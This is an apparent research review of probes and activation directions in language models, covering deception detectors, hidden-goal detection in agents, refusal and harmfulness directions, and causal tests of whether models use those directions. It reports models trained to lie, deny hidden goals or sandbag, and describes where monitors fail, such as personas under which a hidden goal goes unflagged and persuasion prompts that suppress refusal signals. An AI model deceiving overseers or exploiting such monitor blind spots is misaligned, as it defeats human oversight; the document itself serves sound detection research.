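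Passing these tests doesn't rule out other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests but only 0.171 on the characters' answers. The new probe also doesn't address harmless falsehoods. It is meant to flag a false statement even when it suits the character, so it would probably flag the medieval peasant and the game of wrong answers too.

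*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach on a much larger scale, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation. In many of them, the model gives a true or false answer and the user then asks whether it was accurate. The model lies if it says "No" after a true answer or "Yes" after a false one. The data include both replies after both kinds of answer, so a probe can't identify lies from the word "Yes" alone or from whether the earlier answer was false alone.

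The probes were tested on AI agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. The best probes identified the steps that served the hidden task with an AUROC of up to 0.987. Some of the probes are small neural networks that combine many layers and tokens, but on the larger models an average of linear probes from several layers usually came within 0.05 of them, so much of the success seems to come from the data. Kimi K3 was an exception, with 0.89 for the linear average and 0.98 for the best probes.

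Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer some users towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. They compared its false denials with the same denials from a model that didn't have this goal, where they were true. After they removed the written reasoning, one of the neural-network probes separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995. A classifier that used only the text could not have done this, because the two sets of transcripts had the same structure.

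Another result is evidence against the idea that the probe was responding to a topic familiar from training. The first model promotes the company only to business customers. When its system prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the denials, although the model's weights were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, a model that the probe doesn't flag under one persona may still have a hidden goal under another.

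Results were mixed across eight models with hidden goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, including the one above, but only 0.63 on another. The median was 0.908, about the same as the 0.913 from comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked.

Most of these models came from *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of 13 models trained to lie. The models' written reasoning provides evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector that used activations or reply probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. According to *Did you lie?*, for most earlier models of this kind there is no good evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say, so tests on them may not involve lying.

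A perfect detector of known falsehoods would still miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading true statements from their target. A detector of falsehoods can work as its developer intended and still flag harmless fiction or miss a carefully worded half-truth.

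### Which kinds of lie a probe can detect

Probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on others. Natarajan and colleagues measured this on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B.

| Instruction-pair probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single prompt pair, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best prompt pair for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. The figure of 0.797 makes this look easier than it is, because the best of 16 probes will have scored highest partly by luck. In their tests, the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half in 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. Matching a probe to a kind of deception therefore helps, but the choice is unreliable.

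Probes trained on part of each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain enough information to separate the labels. But these probes can use any confound in their dataset, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 0.797 and 0.993 to a failure to detect deception.

Moustafa and colleagues compared detectors trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, using Mistral Small 3.1. No single kind of lie was best across their four test datasets. At the earlier of two layers, for example, exaggerations worked best for detecting lies about the model's own identity, and omissions worked best for false denials of dangerous knowledge. Training on all three kinds together was never the best choice. A mixture of lies therefore doesn't guarantee a general detector, although this mixture had only 1,000 examples, far fewer than Hollinsworth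 and colleagues used.

On the false denials of dangerous knowledge, logistic regression trained on fabrications ranked replies mostly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at the other. A probe trained on that dataset's own examples, after a follow-up question about deception, reached 0.94 and 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents ordinary fabrications and these denials in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the lies in this dataset are refusals to help with something dangerous, while the honest replies admit to knowing how. A probe that treats cautious replies as honest would rank them backwards. On Gemma 2 27B, a probe trained on all three kinds of lie had an AUROC of 0.35, and using sparse autoencoder features instead of activations lowered this only slightly, to 0.31.

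Another possible remedy is to limit which parts of an activation a probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenes with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. The table shows the AUROC on two datasets not used to train the probe. In one, a trader decides whether to report the use of inside information. In the other, a model deliberately does badly on some tasks (sandbagging).

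| Components the probe can use | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13 or 14 chosen using the test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The bottom row shows that a probe trained only on role-play can work well on other datasets with just a few components. But Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the new dataset to find those components. For the middle row, a language model described each component from the training examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then rated how useful it would be for detecting other deception. Using these ratings closed 78 per cent of the gap between the top and bottom rows for insider trading, but only 25 per cent for sandbagging.

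The descriptions also show why a detector that transfers better may still flag harmless lookalikes. One of the highest-rated components contrasts denials and innocent explanations with specific, incriminating details. It could help detect a guilty trader in a new setting, but an innocent trader would also deny wrongdoing and give an innocent explanation. To test whether the component distinguishes the two traders, a developer would need honest denials of the same accusations, similar to the matched denials Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

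## Checking whether the direction stands for one concept

A detector can pass every test with harmless lookalikes and still combine several concepts in one direction, because developers test only the lookalikes they think of. Refusal is a good case to examine because it is the best-known behaviour that a single direction appears to represent.

### A single direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

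These interventions show that the direction strongly influences refusal, but not what it represents. The instructions were labeled "harmful" or "harmless" rather than "refused" or "answered", but the models refused nearly all the harmful ones, so the difference of means reflects both harm and refusal. The yoga reply fits either concept, since the model may have begun to refuse and then produced a reason, or it may have treated yoga as dangerous and refused because of that. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does, and note that it could represent harm or danger, or nothing with a simple name.

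### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests that have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some are refusals of unsafe requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. Others are refusals of requests that are incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts of one kind and on 32 harmless prompts.

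On Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92, but the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13 with a general safety direction. Small samples don't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosines above 0.95. The typical figure is, if anything, too high, because ten of the 11 directions use harmless prompts from the same pool, and anything unusual about that pool affects all ten.

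Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma along each direction and tested it on 100 prompts it should refuse and 100 it should answer. In a separate test, they removed a safety direction and counted how many prompts of each kind the model still refused, out of 47 it had refused before. The table shows seven of the 11 kinds. The reasons come from another 25 harmful prompts per direction.

| Kind of request | Cosine with general safety direction | Refused when steered: should refuse / should answer | Most common reason given when steered | Still refused without the safety direction |
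|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 100% / 100% | safety (88%) | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 100% / 100% | safety (72%) | 0% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 100% / 100% | safety (100%) | 6% |
| No definite answer | 0.31 | 96% / 93% | inability (92%) | 45% |
| Unsupported abilities | 0.30 | 98% / 97% | inability (100%) | 45% |
| Treats model as a person | 0.23 | 100% / 97% | inability (100%) | 45% |
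| Incomplete | 0.13 | 92% / 94% | unclear request (76%) | 34% |

The steered model refused almost everything, whichever direction the researchers used. Some of this similarity comes from the strength of the steering, since refusal rates cannot exceed 100 per cent. At 60 per cent of that strength, the model refused between 47 per cent of harmless prompts (with the direction for incomplete requests) and 100 per cent (with several safety directions). Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the effects differ at moderate strengths. Even so, every direction produced much the same trade-off, as the model refused more harmless prompts when it refused more harmful ones.

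The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When Gemma was steered along the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it couldn't understand the question. When it was steered along the direction for prompts that treat it as a person, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the second direction produced safety refusals more often than any other kind.

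Removing the safety direction eliminated nearly all of Gemma's safety refusals but left 34 to 45 per cent of the refusals in the four non-safety categories. Across Gemma, Llama and Qwen, 11 to 49 per cent of these non-safety refusals remained, though the figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the test used prompts that Gemma had refused. Removing the direction also eliminated more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals, so the different kinds of refusal must have something in common.

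Joad and colleagues looked for this common part with a sparse autoencoder. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. The other top-ranked features appeared in only some of the lists, and a few matched particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. They conclude that refusal has a shared core and a tail of specialised features.

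The lists probably exaggerate the size of the core, because most of them rely on the same harmless prompts and a list of 1,000 may include many features that barely distinguish the classes. Steering gives better evidence that some shared features matter. A direction averaged from only ten top features raised refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

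### Why one control does not imply one concept

Directions for different concepts can have the same effect on refusal. Suppose an activation has three numbers: the first represents a tendency to refuse, the second harm, and the third missing information. The direction for safety refusals is (1, 1, 0), and the direction for incomplete requests is (1, 0, 1). Adding either direction raises the tendency to refuse by 1, although the cosine between them is 0.5.

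Adding either direction raises the first number by 1, so both make refusal equally likely. One also adds harm and the other adds missing information, which could change the reason the model gives. Removing the safety direction turns the activation of a safety refusal, (1, 1, 0), into (0, 0, 0). It turns the activation of an incomplete request, (1, 0, 1), into (0.5, −0.5, 1), which keeps half the tendency to refuse. The example therefore reproduces the main findings from Gemma with three separate concepts. Real models may work differently, but the steering results don't require the directions to represent a single concept.

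Nor does refusal single out one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions that made refusal steadily more likely when added and stopped refusals of harmful requests when removed, while leaving replies to harmless requests unchanged. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every direction that one can make by adding a few basis directions in non-negative amounts:

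r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The basis directions b are at right angles to each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions.

If every direction in a cone steers the same behavior, naming a detector after that behavior doesn't identify which direction it uses. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) both control refusal, a developer could call either one "the refusal direction". But the activation (2, 0) scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, so the two detectors would flag different texts.

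Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction and found that the activations in later layers also lined up less with another, because each layer computes its output from the altered activations. They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly passed and still affected refusal, and removing several together had a larger effect than removing one.

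Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms. That is plausible, but they trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A model could also store one concept in more than one place, so finding several mechanisms or directions doesn't tell us how many concepts it has.

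### Whether a high score means harm or refusal

A detector named "harm" should flag a harmful request even if the model is about to answer it. A detector of refusal would miss that request, which is usually the one a safety team most wants to catch. In the three-number example, the safety direction can't tell these cases apart:

| Request | Activation | Score on (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
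| Harmful, answered | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Harmless but incomplete, refused | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Most examples in the usual data fall in the first and last rows, which a detector of harm and a detector of refusal would both classify correctly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at two tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat models add a few formatting tokens after each request.

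Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the prompt, a few tokens later. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The same method therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

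Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so refusal rates can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

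The cake result alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because a direction that pushed the model towards saying "No" would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb result is more informative. A direction that represented harm should have kept the answer at "Certainly", but with this one the model answered that a bomb could not cause harm. The direction may represent something as shallow as giving a negative reply. In discussing their results, Zhao and colleagues agree that "refusal" is mainly a functional name and leave open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer.

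Joad and colleagues' data complicate the claim that activations just before the reply represent refusal. If the claim is right, these activations should be similar whether the model refuses a harmful request or a harmless one. In Gemma-2-9B, they computed one direction for refusals of harmful requests and another for refusals of harmless requests, comparing each set with harmless requests that the model answered. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.10. Noise can't explain a value this low. Repeated estimates of the same direction had an average cosine of 0.92 for harmful requests and 0.77 for harmless ones, so two identical directions measured with that much noise would have a cosine of about 0.84. The result depends on the data, since the cosine rose to 0.39 when the direction for harmful requests came from XSTest.

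The two studies may disagree because they used different models or because they counted different replies as refusals. For example, the classifier Joad and colleagues used sometimes counts a request for clarification as a refusal. Either way, a developer can't assume that a direction built from refusals of harmful requests will detect refusal in general.

The choice of token can affect how accurate a detector is. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations at the end of the request. With the model Qwen2, it was 75 per cent accurate on harmful prompts that use persuasion to get an answer, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. They found that some of these prompts weaken the refusal signal much more than the harmfulness signal. A detector that used the refusal direction would tend to miss them.

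The harmfulness direction is vulnerable to such prompts too. *HARC* (2026), which also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, reports that attacks can suppress both before the reply begins. "Harmfulness" may also cover several concepts, because Zhao and colleagues found that its direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. A detector that tracks refusal can't guarantee that the model will refuse. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that a model can compute a refusal signal in earlier layers without expressing it in the reply.

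### Concepts that overlap inside the model

A developer can separate harm from refusal in the data by finding harmful requests that the model answers. Even balanced data may not be enough if the model represents two concepts along similar directions. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied one such pair, validity and plausibility. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and they call it plausible if its conclusion is true in the real world. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but implausible.

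Half of the 1,280 arguments have plausible conclusions and half have implausible ones, and both halves cover the same 64 logical types. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged whether an argument was valid when it had to answer immediately.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model did much better when judging by plausibility would give the right answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average advantage the content effect, which here is (39.1 + 30.5)/2 = 34.8 percentage points.

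They then built a validity direction from these judgements and a plausibility direction from a separate task, in which the models judged single statements true or false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction had cosines of −0.17 to 0.13 with directions for two unrelated concepts. Steering along the plausibility direction in some late layers changed the models' judgements of validity, and steering along the validity direction changed their judgements of truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, content effects tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar.

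The overlap could come partly from the labels, which were the model's own classifications and therefore depended on plausibility. The accuracies in the table imply that about 70 per cent of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35 per cent of those it classified as invalid. Plausibility therefore affects the difference of means even though the dataset is balanced.

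Another result suggests that this explanation is incomplete. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the content effect fell to 9.6 points in Qwen2.5-32B and 1.4 points in Qwen3-14B, so their verdicts depended much less on plausibility. But across all ten models, the two directions were about as similar as before.

The validity and plausibility directions could also share a representation of the favourable verdict, "valid" or "true", that the model is about to give. Both directions come from activations just before the answer, and steering worked only in the later layers, which fits this explanation. The comparison concepts don't rule it out, because their labels, such as "harmless" and "harmful", may not correspond to the same kind of verdict.

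Whatever its cause, the overlap can affect a detector even when it is trained on correct labels and perfectly balanced data. Suppose the true validity and plausibility directions each have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6. The difference of means is then the validity direction alone. A valid argument with an implausible conclusion scores 1, but an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion still scores 0.6. Training on more examples of the same kind wouldn't change these scores.

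A developer who knows about the overlap can correct for it by subtracting 0.6 times the plausibility direction. On the resulting direction, the first argument scores 0.64 and the second scores 0. This correction requires a good plausibility direction, and it works only for concepts the developer has thought of. The corrected detector might also stop tracking which arguments the model itself classifies as valid, because the model's classifications depend on plausibility.

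Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the concepts inside the model. They took the difference between the average activations on the two tasks, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it while the model judged validity. The content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent, so the intervention mostly spread the errors more evenly. They suspect that the overlap comes from the text that models learn from, where valid arguments usually have true premises. If so, cleaning the detector's training data would not remove the source of the overlap.

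### What the highest-scoring texts reveal

People often decide what a direction represents by reading the texts that score highest on it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. One of those numbers, neuron 221, appeared to have a clear meaning, because the questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs.

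When the researchers used passages from Wikipedia instead, the sentences that activated the neuron most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had looked at only one collection could have labeled the neuron with confidence, but the label would have been different for each collection.

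Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82 per cent of the sets that scored highest on a random direction, and only 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents that theme. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

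Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences in one collection may have nothing in common with those in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues still found some directions along which certain words became steadily more common in several collections, and they call these global concepts. For other directions, they found such a trend in only one collection.

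The same problem may affect the features that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma. They had GPT-4 label each feature from the 20 prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 labeled one feature "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data, but "Unsupported modality request" on prompts that asked for abilities the model lacked. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature is polysemantic. It may be, but every prompt in the second set was an unsupported request, so the top 20 would be too, whatever the feature represents.

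An auditor can reduce this risk by ranking texts from many sources together and by also showing the labeller top examples from random directions, without saying which direction each set came from. If the random directions get equally convincing names, the name given to the detector's direction needs other evidence.

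## Checking whether the model uses the direction

A direction can measure the concept it is named after and still have no effect on what the model writes. Suppose an activation has two numbers, deception raises both by 1, and later layers use only the first. A detector with the direction (0, 1) measures deception perfectly, but changing the second number never changes the output. The difference of means is (1, 1), and the model uses only its first component. Steering along (1, 1) would still change the output, because it changes the first number.

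All three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), have an AUROC of 1.0 on this example, so a developer can't determine from labelled text alone which one the model uses. The developer has to change the activation and observe the output. In an early version of this test, researchers find a direction with a linear probe, remove it, and measure how much the model's performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* credits this version to Elazar and colleagues.

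Removing the direction sets the score to zero, a value the model may never produce on ordinary text. If the output changes, the cause could be the missing information or an activation unlike any the later layers normally receive.

### Swapping a value between two prompts

An interchange intervention reduces this risk by using a value from a real prompt. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and replaces the base activation's component along the direction with the source's component:

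h_base becomes h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the base activation is (1, 2, 5) and the source activation is (5, 4, 1). Their scores are 2.2 and 6.2, so the swap adds 4v to the base and gives (3.4, 5.2, 5). The new activation has the source's score of 6.2, and the part of the base at right angles to v is unchanged, including the third number.

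The test also requires a specific change in the model's output. Emneby and colleagues applied it to birth years in Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. They gave the model a famous person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit is the decade. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, swapping along a direction that the model uses for birth year should move its prediction from 2 towards 8. An erratic change would fail this test, although a looser test might count it as an effect.

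### Why a probe can favour directions that the model ignores

Emneby and colleagues compared three directions to see how the method of fitting a probe affects the result. The first came from ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the squared error of the predicted birth year. The second came from ridge regression, which adds to that error a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The third came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction until interchanges along it have the intended effect on the output, regardless of how well the direction predicts birth year.

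The difference between the first two follows from a short calculation. Describe each activation by its principal components. Their values are uncorrelated across the data, so one can work out the weight on each component separately. For one component, let z be an example's value along it and f the target, both with their averages subtracted. The best weight w minimises

Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

where the sum runs over the n examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz² + λ) = Σzf, and dividing by n gives

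w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of z with the target and the variance is that of z. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0.

With no penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a component along which activations barely vary can get a large weight from a small covariance. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.8 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.2 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second component. Adding a penalty with λ/n set to 0.1 changes the weights to 0.195 and 0.01.

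A low-variance component can easily get such a covariance by chance. If the component is unrelated to the target, its covariance in a sample of n examples is typically about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. In the example, with a target variance of 1 and 100 examples, that is exactly 0.001. Dividing by the component's variance gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero. Haufe and colleagues found a related problem in brain recordings, where channels with no signal got large weights. In a language model, though, a researcher can test the direction by intervening on it.

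Besides Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues used a toy model with four layers and 64 numbers per activation. It was trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, where the best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each state. The probes predict those three probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, each probe spans a plane, and the angle in the table is the larger of the two angles between planes.

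| Model | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |
| Toy model | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy model | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
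| Toy model | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |

The probe loss is the average squared error in predicting the target. For Llama-2-7B, the intervention loss is the average squared gap between the decade the model predicts after a swap and the source person's decade. Least squares has the lowest probe loss in both models, but its intervention loss on Llama-2-7B is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge and DAS directions roughly halve that loss.

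This is partly because swapping two people's activations along the least-squares direction hardly changes them. They typically differ about a thirteenth as much along that direction as along the ridge direction. The test is still fair to the least-squares probe, since the question is whether the model uses the differences that actually occur.

Testing on new data does not reliably expose the problem. It did on Llama-2-7B, where a fifth of the examples were held out. The least-squares loss rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the toy model, however, least squares predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than ridge did, yet steering with the least-squares direction still had almost no effect. The main toy results also use every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so they contain no sampling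 noise. The quiet components have some small covariance with the target for another reason, which Emneby and colleagues leave open, and least squares magnifies this covariance in the same way.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether many components that do nothing individually could have an effect together. They used DAS to search combinations of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama-2-7B and found no direction that had a real effect. They also checked that ridge regression was not simply choosing the components that vary most. The highest-variance component in Llama-2-7B has about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, which gives that component little weight.

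The ridge result is more modest than "faithful" might suggest. If every swap moved the prediction the same fraction of the way to the source's decade, an intervention loss of 7.1 would mean moving it about 28 per cent of the way, and DAS would move it only 32 per cent. Emneby and colleagues also chose the ridge penalty by intervention loss, so a developer who chooses it by accuracy may get a worse direction.

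The evidence for safety detectors is indirect. The derivation covers probes that predict a number, whereas most detectors use logistic regression or a difference of means. Neither birth years nor the toy model's hidden states are related to safety. The derivation also gives a reason to distrust unpenalised probes, but it doesn't guarantee that penalised ones can be trusted.

### Detection and steering favour different directions

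As λ grows, the variance in the formula's denominator matters less, and the weights become proportional to the covariances. With two classes, those covariances are proportional to the difference between the class means. A difference of means is therefore a ridge probe with an extremely large penalty, which keeps low-variance components from dominating it. That penalty may be too large, since on Llama-2-7B the intervention loss rose again when λ was increased too far.

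Sadeghi and Becker looked for the best direction between the two extremes, using truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Their directions ranged from one fully adjusted for the spread within each class, like the whitened direction in the role-play example, to the plain difference of means. In every model and for both concepts, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected best was. In a wider check over ten layers, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

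The exact optimum was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered the model 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing matched those used for steering.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds the directions in which a change most affects later layers, then trains a probe that can use only those directions. The restricted probes steered the model much better than ordinary ones and kept most of their ability to detect the concept. An ordinary probe therefore gets some of its accuracy from parts of the activation that have little effect on the output.

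Adjusting for the spread within each class can remove a confound such as role-play and usually improves detection, but it tends to move the detector away from the directions that affect behaviour. A developer who wants both better detection and a direction that affects behaviour may need two directions, and then has to say which one an intervention tested.

### Truth and lies

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true or false. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing it at one layer changed the model's answer on only 18.1 per cent of the statements, so the model does use the direction, but to a limited extent.

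They then used a sparse autoencoder to find out which parts of the direction mattered. They ranked its 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each feature aligns with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's answer is to that feature. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. The table shows what happened when they removed different sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in probe score |
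|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe moved the score about three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. An auditor who explained a high score by listing the best-aligned features would mostly list features with little influence on the output. Ranking features by a combination of alignment and how active they are worked better. Removing the top 16 features in this combined ranking changed 17.6 per cent of the answers and moved the score the most, by 0.40.

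Even the effective features push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is correct, so they do not control honesty. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. An interchange between a true and a false statement would have been a sharper test, because the expected change in each answer would have been known in advance.

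A truth direction may also track a model's answers without causing them. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called 41 to 89 per cent of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent normally, and the truth probes' scores shifted in the same direction. Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13 per cent, so the shift in scores does not show that the persona changes the answers by changing what the model represents as true. Another probe, at the position where the model gives its answer, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect.

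### Perfect detection of made-up places

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2-2B invents an answer roughly 70 per cent of the time when asked about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. Yet from layer 5 of 26 onwards, both a linear probe and a difference of means on its activations perfectly separated 50 questions about made-up things from 50 about real ones (AUROC 1.000).

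Pushing Gemma along the difference of means made it refuse less often and invent more, when it should have become more cautious. Galeone and colleagues suggest that the direction mostly reflects differences in how the prompts are built. If so, the direction was also misnamed, but the probes separated obscure real things from well-known ones too, which is hard to explain by wording alone.

Galeone and colleagues compared this with a formatting habit. When Gemma 2-2B produces JSON, it always wraps it in marks that display it as code. They built a direction by subtracting the model's output weights for the code mark from its output weights for the opening bracket of plain JSON. This direction distinguished the two formats, and adding it in the last six layers removed the code marks in every case. None of 100 random directions did so.

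The contrast is harder to interpret than it looks. Output weights turn the final activation into a probability for each possible next token, so adding the weights for a bracket to the activations late in the model makes a bracket more likely almost by construction. The difference of means is computed from activations, so adding it has no such built-in effect.

Much of the paper concerns the angle between a direction for detecting made-up things and a direction for refusing. The refusal direction is the average of the output weights for words such as "No" and "cannot", minus the average for words such as "The" and "Yes". The first detection direction, a difference of means, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. A second, also built from output weights, had a cosine of 0.12 in Gemma 2-2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models from three families. Galeone and colleagues regard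 this consistency as a stable property of language models.

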